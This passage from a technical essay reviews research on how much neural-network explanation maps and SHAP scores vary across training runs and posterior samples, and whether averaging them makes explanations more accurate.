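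The watermark experiment in the same paper shows the opposite case. Many horse photographs in the Pascal VOC 2007 data set carry a photographer's watermark, and earlier research had found that networks trained on this data use it to recognise horses. In both the preprint and the journal version, the watermark appears in the 5th percentile map, so it had positive relevance in at least 95% of draws. A faithful map of the horse classifier has to highlight the watermark, which would lower the map's score on a localisation test. The journal version adds a network trained on ImageNet, for which a Chinese-language watermark in the centre of the image counted as evidence for the classes "carton" and "monitor".

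A bright patch over the watermark in a single heatmap could be a quirk of that map. The percentile map shows agreement across draws, which makes this less likely. But if the draws came from dropout, as in the paper's other VGG16 experiments, they all share one trained network and most of its layers, so their agreement doesn't show that a retrained network would also use the watermark. High certainty also doesn't mean that a feature is spurious, since the preprint's pictures mark the person riding the horse as highly certain too. To confirm that the classifier depends on the watermark, a researcher would still need to erase it and see whether the prediction changes.

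An earlier experiment by the same group comes closer to measuring faithfulness, and its results favour the other end of the distribution. In their 2020 paper on Bayesian LRP, Bykov and colleagues used pixel flipping, which replaces pixels with random values in order of relevance and measures how fast the score for the true class falls. On 1,000 MNIST digits and 300 ImageNet photographs, replacing the top pixels of the 5th percentile map lowered the score faster than replacing those of the standard LRP map, especially over roughly the first 12% of pixels. The median map did about as well as standard LRP.

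The Intersection therefore did best at finding the pixels that mattered most to the network, although it had the worst AUC on the digits with random backgrounds. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two experiments used different images and networks, but they make it hard to claim that one percentile is the most informative overall. Subtracting the spread removes pixels whose relevance depends on which units drop out. In a photograph of a castle, for example, standard LRP also gave positive relevance to a lamppost, but the lamppost's score was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th.

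The journal paper states three limits. First, its conclusions depend on the chosen approximation, and it does not claim to recover the modes of the true posterior. Second, there is no standard way to measure faithfulness for a distribution of explanations. Third, the work includes no full evaluation with human users. The lack of a standard measure need not have prevented the group from testing the percentile maps, since each is a single map and the group had already applied pixel flipping to such maps in 2020.

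### The spread depends on how the networks are sampled

How much explanations vary also depends on the approximation that produced them. In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) studied this for the features inside the networks. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an arbitrary image until it activates part of a network as strongly as possible. The resulting image shows what that part responds to. They then trained a separate model to measure how similar two such images are, ignoring shifts and rotations.

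In one example, only four of ten sampled networks correctly labelled a photograph of a farm with no visible animals. The visualisations for the other six contained shapes resembling farm animals. When the researchers pasted in a tiny sheep from another photograph, all ten networks labelled the scene a farm. This example is a single hand-picked image, but the edit tests the explanation by changing the input, which the watermark experiment did not do.

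At commonly used rates, dropout produced more diverse features than MultiSWAG, which here fitted Gaussians around ten separately trained solutions. This is surprising if diversity measures how much of the posterior a method covers. Some of dropout's diversity may come from damage to the network, since a 25% dropout rate reduced accuracy on photographs of places to 51.7%, compared with 55.6% for the ordinary network and 56.6% for MultiSWAG.

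Grinwald and colleagues also found that in wider networks, features differed less between separately trained solutions and more among samples around one solution. If heatmaps follow the same pattern, the spread around one solution should be a better guide to how much retraining would change a heatmap in wide networks than in narrow ones.

### Does uncertainty show which explanations will change?

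A user with one network and a set of posterior draws would like to know which scores to distrust. The uncertainty of the prediction would be a convenient guide, because many systems already compute it. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, tested whether it is enough, using three data sets about credit and insurance risk.

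For each data set, one study trained the best of 408 model configurations 100 times, changing only the initial weights and batch order. It then computed SHAP values for 1,000 people, using the same random samples for every network so that SHAP's own noise could not cause differences. Depending on the data set and the version of SHAP, the top five features or their signs differed between two networks 47% to 88% of the time.

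They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its epistemic part, which comes from disagreement among the networks. If network $i$ gives the class probabilities $p_i$, and $H$ is the entropy, this is

$$H\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H[p_i]$$

Epistemic uncertainty is zero when every network gives the same probabilities. If it were a good guide to how much the explanations for each person agree, it would have a strongly negative rank correlation with that agreement. Across experimental set-ups, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 on two of the data sets and from −0.34 to −0.58 on the third, where the relationship was weak to moderate and in the expected direction. Some of these set-ups compared the best models from the whole search, not just retrained copies.

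The reason is that a prediction depends on the function's value at one point, while an explanation depends on its shape around that point. In the earlier two-feature classifier, for example, the posterior draws gave the same prediction but different scores. Brunet and colleagues also analyse ridge regression, where the score of feature $k$ is its weight times its value. Among models that fit almost equally well, that weight can vary more when feature $k$ is positively correlated with another feature, much as with the two identical pixels earlier.

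Grinwald and colleagues report a high correlation between the diversity of learned features and output uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the point above, but a feature visualisation describes a network rather than an input. Their result can therefore show that more varied sets of networks make more uncertain predictions, but not which person's explanation will change.

Some methods draw a heatmap of a prediction's uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) maps the regions where a network lacks evidence and those where its evidence conflicts. These maps explain why a prediction is uncertain but don't measure how uncertain an explanation is, and Brunet and colleagues' results are a reason not to substitute one for the other.

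### Intervals that contain the right explanation

The spread of the explanations themselves is more natural to use. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) ask when an interval around a feature's score can be trusted to contain the true value. They define the true value as the score that the same attribution method would give for the model that generated the data.

Their Bayesian method takes percentiles of the explanations of posterior draws, much as Bykov and colleagues do. It has an exact guarantee if the draws come from the true posterior, because the true model is then statistically just like another draw, given the data. With 19 draws, the true score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls between the lowest and highest scores from the draws 90% of the time.

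They checked this by simulation with a linear model, where exact posterior draws are easy to obtain. Each data set had 100 examples and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The target coverage was 95% for every method.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (explain 100 fitted models) | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Bayesian, prior with the wrong mean | 75% | 0.86 |
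| Conformal, correct prior | 96% | 1.05 |
| Conformal, prior with the wrong mean | 99% | 1.06 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The naive method resembles what many people do, and its intervals were about a quarter as wide as they needed to be. The frequentist method includes every model whose loss is close enough to the best model's, and its intervals were too wide to be useful. The Bayesian intervals were accurate when the prior was right, but their coverage fell to 75% when the true weights were centred on 1 and the prior on 0.

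A neural network's posterior can't be sampled exactly, and its prior doesn't reflect anyone's actual beliefs, so the 95% figure doesn't carry over. For such cases Marx and colleagues propose the conformal method, which avoids sampling the posterior. It draws a network from the prior, uses it to label the existing inputs, trains a new network on those labels, and measures how far apart the two networks' explanations are. After many repetitions, a high percentile of these distances gives the width of the interval around the real network's explanation.

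They applied this to convolutional networks trained on MNIST, where the intervals became negligible by 10,000 training images. This is hard to reconcile with how much heatmaps vary between training runs on other image data sets. A possible reason is that networks drawn from a prior produce labels quite unlike real ones, and the guarantee only holds on average over such networks. The method also requires a training run for each repetition, and their tabular experiments used 100 repetitions. With that much compute, an engineer could train an ensemble of 100 networks on the real labels and observe the variation directly.

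*But Are You Sure?* concerns a feature's true importance in the data rather than the importance another training run would give it. An interval can contain one of these values without the other. If every training run understates a feature's importance by the same amount, a narrow interval will contain the result of every retraining but never the true value.

### Does the spread grow when the network knows less?

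Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, propose two simpler tests. In the weight test, they replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting near the input. In the label test, they train a network on shuffled labels. Both tests destroy the network's information about the task, so its explanations should vary more.

One study compared ensembles, dropout, Flipout and a variant of dropout that removes individual weights, using a small network that predicts California house prices. Only the ensembles consistently passed its tests. Under Flipout, the spread shrank as more layers became random.

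The comparison probably favours ensembles. Ensemble members differ in every layer, while the other methods made only the last layer uncertain. And if each member gets its own random weights, the members will disagree almost automatically. With the other methods, the spread also depends on the scale of the random weights. If these are smaller than the trained weights, the gradients and their standard deviation both shrink. Dividing the spread by the size of the mean map would help correct for this.

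The results on CIFAR-10 images are less convincing than the paper suggests. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested only dropout on these images, and judged that both attribution methods passed because the maps became less similar to the originals. But in their integrated gradients example, the standard deviation map became almost blank as the weights were randomised. Their criterion requires uncertainty to increase, so this looks like a failure. The label test hardly changed this map, with a structural similarity of 0.89 between the versions for true and shuffled labels.

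More generally, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that an explanation can score well on tests of this type partly because it contains random noise, which changes when the weights do. A method for measuring spread should pass these checks, but passing gives little information about which features will change when the network is retrained.

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) construct SHAP intervals for decision trees and random forests. The intervals are meant to reflect small changes in the training data, which they represent by adding a few examples with unknown labels. If a leaf contains 60 examples, 20 of them in the target class, one more example would put the leaf's probability for that class between 20/61 and 21/61. SHAP values are linear in these probabilities, so a range for each leaf gives a range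 for each feature's SHAP value.

Their intervals assume a fixed tree structure. As they point out, small changes in the data can also produce a very different tree, and the intervals don't include this variation. A Laplace approximation around one neural network has much the same limitation.

### A coverage test for retraining

None of these studies checks whether the spread of explanations from one neural network predicts the explanations from other training runs. A coverage test could settle this. A researcher could train networks as in the retraining test proposed earlier, but with ordinary weight decay and perhaps 40 networks. For each of several hundred test inputs, they would use the posterior around each network to produce 100 heatmaps, then compute the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scores for every feature. If the method is well calibrated, the scores from the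 other 39 trained networks would fall inside this interval 90% of the time.

Methods that sample around one solution will probably give intervals that are too narrow to cover explanations from other training runs reliably. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.6 between basins, 0.4 within a basin and 0.3 for a trained network's gap from its basin average. If all of these are Gaussian, a 90% interval built from one basin extends 1.04 either side of that basin's average. The score of a network from another run differs from that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 1.22$, so the interval would contain it only about 60% of the time.

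An ensemble would be a useful control. A newly trained network is statistically no different from the existing members, so the ranking argument applies to it exactly, and the range of 19 members' scores should contain the score of a 20th network 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the experiment probably contains a mistake. Using small tabular networks, like the thousands that Ley and colleagues trained, would keep the compute manageable.

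Coverage alone isn't enough, because a very wide interval always achieves it. The researcher should also report the intervals' widths, and rescale the maps to a common magnitude so that differences in the networks' overall scale don't count as disagreement. For the margin of error, the independent units are the 40 networks, not the thousands of pixels.

The test should also check whether the spread identifies the features whose scores vary most across the 40 retraining runs. For each input, the researcher can rank the features by their spread under one posterior and compare this with a ranking by actual variation across the runs. The digit experiment suggests using the absolute size of each score in a single MAP explanation as a baseline. Large scores tend to vary more, so the spread could appear to predict variation across runs while adding nothing to the MAP explanation.

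If the spread beats that baseline but the intervals are too narrow, a few extra training runs would be enough to estimate a factor by which to widen them. If the spread doesn't beat the baseline, 100 posterior draws would be a poor use of compute for this purpose, and even a second training run might be more informative.

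## Is a steadier explanation a more accurate one?

A program that displayed the same image for every photograph and every network would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. Similarly, averaging every heatmap with one fixed image cuts the variance across training runs to a quarter without adding any information about the classifier.

Some real attribution methods come close to this. Adebayo and others, cited by Woerl and colleagues, found that many popular saliency maps can be independent of the higher layers' weights, and can stay the same even when the network is trained on randomly shuffled labels. An edge detector would behave this way, since it outlines the horse whatever the network has learned. Stability therefore counts in a map's favour only if the map also changes when the classifier's behaviour does.

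Averaging over networks passes that test, because the average depends on what the networks learned. Whether the average is more accurate than one network's map depends on what the reader wants to know about.

### The network, the averaged predictor and the data

A heatmap can be about the one network in use, about the averaged predictor, or about the pattern in the data that training was meant to find. Suppose that the maps from different training runs have mean $\mu$ and a variance of $V$, summed over all pixels. Let $B$ be the squared distance between $\mu$ and the correct map of the pattern in the data. If the attribution method is linear in the function, and a network's own map counts as the correct explanation of that network, the expected squared errors are:

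| What the map should explain | One network's map | Average of $n$ networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| One network in use, trained separately from the $n$ | 0 (its own map) | $V(1 + 1/n)$ |
| The predictor that averages the $n$ networks | $V(1 - 1/n)$ | 0 |
| The pattern in the data | $B + V$ | $B + V/n$ |

Averaging removes the variation between runs. This helps when explaining the pattern in the data, because the variation is noise there, but it hides a real property of the network in use. As an explanation of that network, the average still has an error of about $V$, however large $n$ gets.

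Woerl and colleagues mostly want to use explanations to learn about the data. A pathologist, for example, might train a classifier on tissue images only to learn which visible features predict how a patient will do. The researchers contrast this with checking whether a classifier's decisions are fair, where the aim is to understand the classifier itself.

### Why did the lender refuse?

Suppose a lender trains ten networks with different seeds and uses one of them. All ten would reject a certain applicant. Nine would reject her because of her low income, and the scores for income and debt in their explanations are $(-2, 0)$. The one in use would reject her because of her debts, with scores of $(0, -2)$. The average over all ten is $(-1.8, -0.2)$, so a letter based on the average would list income as the main reason. If she found a better-paid job and applied again, the lender's network would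 still reject her, because her income never affected its decision.

Real lending data could easily produce this kind of split. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, income and debt-to-income ratio typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85, and each can rank as the most important feature by SHAP value in about half of 20 retrained models. The paper's remedy, DASH, averages SHAP values over independently trained models and leaves the deployed model unchanged. This makes it easy to adopt, but the decision and its explanation then come from different functions.

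The same paper has a short proof that no ranking of the features can avoid the conflict. A ranking is faithful to a network if it orders the features as that network's scores do, stable if it is the same for every network, and complete if it has no ties. Suppose one network scores income above debt and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income, and a stable ranking then puts income first for both networks, which is wrong for the second. Averaging avoids this by giving up completeness. If the two features are interchangeable, their average scores approach a tie as the number of models grows. With a finite number of models the scores rarely tie exactly, so in the paper, two features count as tied unless their mean scores differ by at least 1.96 standard errors. A tie summarizes the networks well as a group, but it is still wrong about the one in use.

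Which kind of faithfulness matters is partly a legal and practical question. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of measure should depend on the form of the explanation, what the rules require it to disclose and the purpose of disclosing it. Its case study is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. If such a notice is meant to tell applicants what actually counted against them, the lender should explain the network it used.

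The lender could instead make its decisions with the averaged predictor. For linear attribution methods, the averaged map would then be the right one, and the predictions might improve too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that predict people's ratings of an image's authenticity. The average prediction of 60 pruned networks was more accurate than any single model's, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.73.

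Using ten networks instead of one means each decision takes ten forward passes. The lender also has to store, validate and monitor all ten, and some applicants near the threshold will get a different decision.

Shortcuts tend to bring the original problem back. The lender could train one small network to imitate the average, but its gradients could differ from the average's even if its decisions matched. Explaining the average from its outputs alone is also unreliable. For the image-authenticity ensemble, LIME's simple models tracked the predictions reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7, but LIME's maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with maps derived from the ensemble itself.

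Adding noise to the weights of one network avoids the extra training. But as Ley and colleagues note, averaging the noisy copies smooths the decision region as well as the explanation. A lender that uses the smoothed explanation should therefore also make its decisions with the smoothed network, which takes one forward pass per copy.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test whether an explanation has found the pattern in the data by building a known pattern into the data themselves. In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (2021), Janizek, Dincer and colleagues built 240 such data sets, each with 100 input features. Depending on the data set, the features were independent random numbers, random numbers that included tightly correlated groups of five, or gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. The outcome depended on about ten of the features, through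 formulas that ranged from a weighted sum to pairs in which one feature had to be high and the other low. An explanation scored 1 if it ranked all of those features above the rest and about 0 if its ranking was random.

When the features were independent and the formula was linear, every method tested was perfect. With real gene activity, all the methods tended to do poorly, and results varied widely between models of the same type. Picking the most accurate model did not solve this. Among 20 neural networks, the correlation between test error and the explanation's score was 0.02 on one data set and −0.22 on another. But with only 20 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in absolute value to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

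Janizek and colleagues trained 20 models on resampled versions of the data, averaged their outputs and explained the averaged output. On the gene data with nonlinear outcomes, explanations of the ensembles identified more of the true features than explanations of single models did, and their scores varied less. The p-value was below 0.001 in all four plotted comparisons.

Averaging can make an explanation more accurate. Suppose gene A affects the outcome and gene B is nearly a copy of A. An explanation of one network may assign all the importance to B and rank A among the irrelevant genes. Averaged over many networks, A and B each get about half the importance and the irrelevant genes' scores shrink towards zero, so A ranks near the top. But the average still can't show which of the two genes affects the outcome, and a biologist would need an experiment to find out.

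This is good evidence that ensembles can be more accurate about the data, but it doesn't directly test a posterior-averaged heatmap. The models predicted numbers rather than classes, and the importance scores measured how much each gene reduced the prediction error across the whole data set. That measure isn't linear in the function, so averaging the 20 models' separate explanations would have given a different result from explaining their average.

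The definition of a "correct" explanation can also favour averaging. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested boosted decision trees on synthetic data and defined accuracy as agreement with an equal split of credit among correlated features. Averages over many seeds tend towards an equal split because each feature is equally likely to get extra credit from a given seed. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the score as agreement with a chosen target. If only one feature in each group had affected the outcome, as with gene A, an equal split would have been wrong.

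### Tests that remove features

The usual way to test an explanation of the network in use is to change the input and see whether the output responds as the attribution predicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several versions of this test and notes that they are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept. If either of two features is enough for a classifier's prediction and an image has both, the prediction stays the same whether the top feature is removed or is the only one kept. The explanation then looks useless by comprehensiveness and perfect by sufficiency.

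Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, used tests like these to choose how to average. They averaged the maps that several attribution methods produced for one network, so this was not an average over networks. Their main measure of faithfulness is infidelity:

$$Q(R) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I \cdot R(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\right]$$

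Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $I \cdot R(x)$ is the change in output predicted from the map, and the rest is the actual change in output. They prove that the average map's error equals the average error of the separate maps, minus a term for how much those maps disagree. The proof needs only a squared error and a fixed target, so it applies to maps from any source.

For example, suppose the correct score for a pixel is 3 and two maps give it the scores below. The disagreement term is 1 in every case.

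| Scores in the two maps | Average score | Average squared error of the two maps | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 and 7 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The average is always more accurate than the typical map, but it can be less accurate than the best one. If two maps give scores of 3 and 5 and the correct score is 3, averaging gives 4, which is worse than the first map's score. The lender is in this position when it averages its own network's map with those of networks it doesn't use. If the scores are 5 and 7, both are far too high, and averaging barely helps.

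Decker and colleagues chose the weights separately for each image, to minimise either infidelity or the map's sensitivity to small input changes. These are some of their results for a ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. Lower is better in every column.

| Explanation | Instability under input changes | Infidelity | Change in confidence after removing the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 9.13 | 3.50 | −0.58 |
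| Guided backpropagation | 3.61 | 3.21 | −3.09 |
| Plain average of seven methods | 5.33 | 3.16 | −2.21 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 5.73 | 2.82 | −2.66 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 | −3.36 |

The plain average was much steadier than the input gradient, but its infidelity was no better than that of the best single method, which scored 3.14. Choosing the weights for stability gave a less faithful map than choosing them for faithfulness when measured by infidelity, but a more faithful one when measured by pixel removal. So even for one network and one set of maps, whether the steadier explanation was more accurate depended on the test.

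The result for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, is a reason for caution about the removal test. Its maps seem to depend little on training, yet it caused the biggest drop at 10% of any single method. A map that only outlines the main object might do well on this test, because removing the object usually hurts the prediction.

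A related guarantee holds for averages over networks. For a given change to the input, let $e_s$ be the error that network $s$'s map makes in predicting that network's output. The averaged map's error in predicting the averaged output is the mean of the $e_s$, and the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares. The averaged map's infidelity to the averaged predictor is therefore no higher than the average infidelity of the individual maps to their own networks. This holds for any attribution method, linear or not. Some of the improvement may be trivial, though, because an averaged function is often flatter, which makes its changes easier to predict.

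### NoiseGrad: averaging without a posterior

In *NoiseGrad* (2021), Bykov, Hedström and colleagues multiply every trained weight by random noise, compute a map, repeat this about ten times and average the maps:

$$w_i^{(s)} = \hat{w}_i\, \eta_i^{(s)}, \qquad \eta_i^{(s)} \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \tau^2)$$

They recommend increasing $\tau$ until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over chance. A network that is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes would drop to 86%.

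The paper describes the noise as a crude stand-in for a tempered posterior, a posterior flattened so that less probable weights are sampled more often. In the later journal paper on Bayesian explanations, Bykov and colleagues say that NoiseGrad is not tied to a Bayesian posterior. The later description is more accurate, because a weight varies more under a posterior when the data constrain it less, but under NoiseGrad it varies in proportion to its own size. For instance, if the weight on an always-zero pixel started at zero, NoiseGrad would leave it there, even though the data don't constrain it.

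They tested the method on 256 images of digits on photographic backgrounds, using a small residual network and the absolute input gradient. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the total attribution of the altered pixels and the resulting change in output. Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map under small changes to the input.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
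|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad (noise in the input) | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad (noise in the weights) | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad (both) | 0.370 | 0.015 |

NoiseGrad made the explanation maps much steadier and perhaps slightly more accurate. It cut their sensitivity by 71% but raised their faithfulness by only 0.022, a small gain compared with the standard deviation in faithfulness across images, which was about 0.15.

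Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input can improve the explanation of even a single network, because the plain gradient is often a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Suppose the logit is $x + 0.1 \sin(50x)$, where $x is$ a feature. Its gradient, $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, swings between −4 and 6 as $x$ changes by about 0.06, but changing $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers the logit by about 1. Averaging out the ripple gives a gradient near 1, which better predicts the effect of removing the feature.

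### Is it the Bayesian part that helps?

There is one argument for accuracy that applies specifically to the posterior. Suppose the true function is one that the network can represent, the prior is right and the posterior is exact. If $R^*$ is the true function's map and $a$ is any map a researcher might report, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert R^* - a \rVert^2 \mid D\right] = \lVert \bar{R}(x) - a \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert R^* - \bar{R}(x) \rVert^2 \mid D\right]$$

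The second term doesn't depend on $a$, so the posterior average has the lowest expected squared error of any explanation, including the MAP one. For example, if the truth is equally likely to be $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, reporting $(0.5, 0.5)$ has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for guessing either. However, the average never matches the truth exactly, which a guess does half the time.

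Real neural networks don't meet these conditions, so a fitted posterior may not work better than averaging methods that need less computation. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that it does. Janizek and colleagues resampled the data, Ley and colleagues added equal noise to every weight in a layer, and NoiseGrad added noise in proportion to each weight. All three reported improvements without fitting a posterior.

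Caraker and colleagues ran a control that would help here, though for boosted trees. Their full method trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the weak ones and averages a diverse subset of the rest. They compared it with retraining under different seeds and averaging. In a synthetic test with features correlated at 0.9, both methods had a stability of about 0.98, against 0.958 for the best single model. A single model with about as many trees as the whole ensemble was the least stable, at 0.938, so the benefit didn't come from size. On a breast cancer data set, the full method raised stability from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.925, but it beat plain seed-averaging by only 0.063.

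A fair control for a Laplace approximation could use the same trained networks but shuffle the fitted variances among the weights within each layer, then rescale the noise until it lowered accuracy as much as the real posterior draws did. Both versions would disturb the network about equally, but only the original would use information about which weights the data constrain. Both versions and SmoothGrad should get the same number of gradient computations, and every map should be scored against the same target, such as the network in use or a planted pattern. If the shuffled noise did as well as the posterior, the benefit would be due to averaging.

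### Errors that every run shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If $B = 1$ and $V = 4$, one map of the pattern in the data has an expected error of 5, an average of ten has 1.4, and an average of 100 has 1.04. More runs cannot bring the error below 1. Two teams that each averaged 100 networks would get almost the same map, with almost the same mistake, and their agreement would make the map look trustworthy.

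Shared errors can come from the data, as with the watermarked horse photographs. An explanation that highlights the watermark is correct about networks that use it, but wrong about what distinguishes horses. Using photographs from a different source would help, but resampling the same photographs wouldn't, because the resampled sets would have watermarks too.

Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove errors that come from the architecture. A Grad-CAM map from the last layer of the ResNet18 used by Woerl and colleagues has a 4-by-4 grid, so it can't separate two small details in the same cell, however many of these networks are averaged. They write that an ideal method would average over architectures as well as seeds, but that it is hard to say which architectures to include, and that training them all would take a lot of computation.

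The attribution method can also produce the same error in every network. Suppose each network's logit is $\min(x, 1)$ and the input is $x = 2$. The gradient is zero in every network, so the average gradient is also zero, although removing the feature by setting $x$ to 0 would lower the logit by 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the correct score of 1 with a single network. Decker and colleagues warn that "any uniform weakness might also compromise the aggregation" and recommend combining diverse methods, which can help here only if at least one of them gives the saturated feature a nonzero score.
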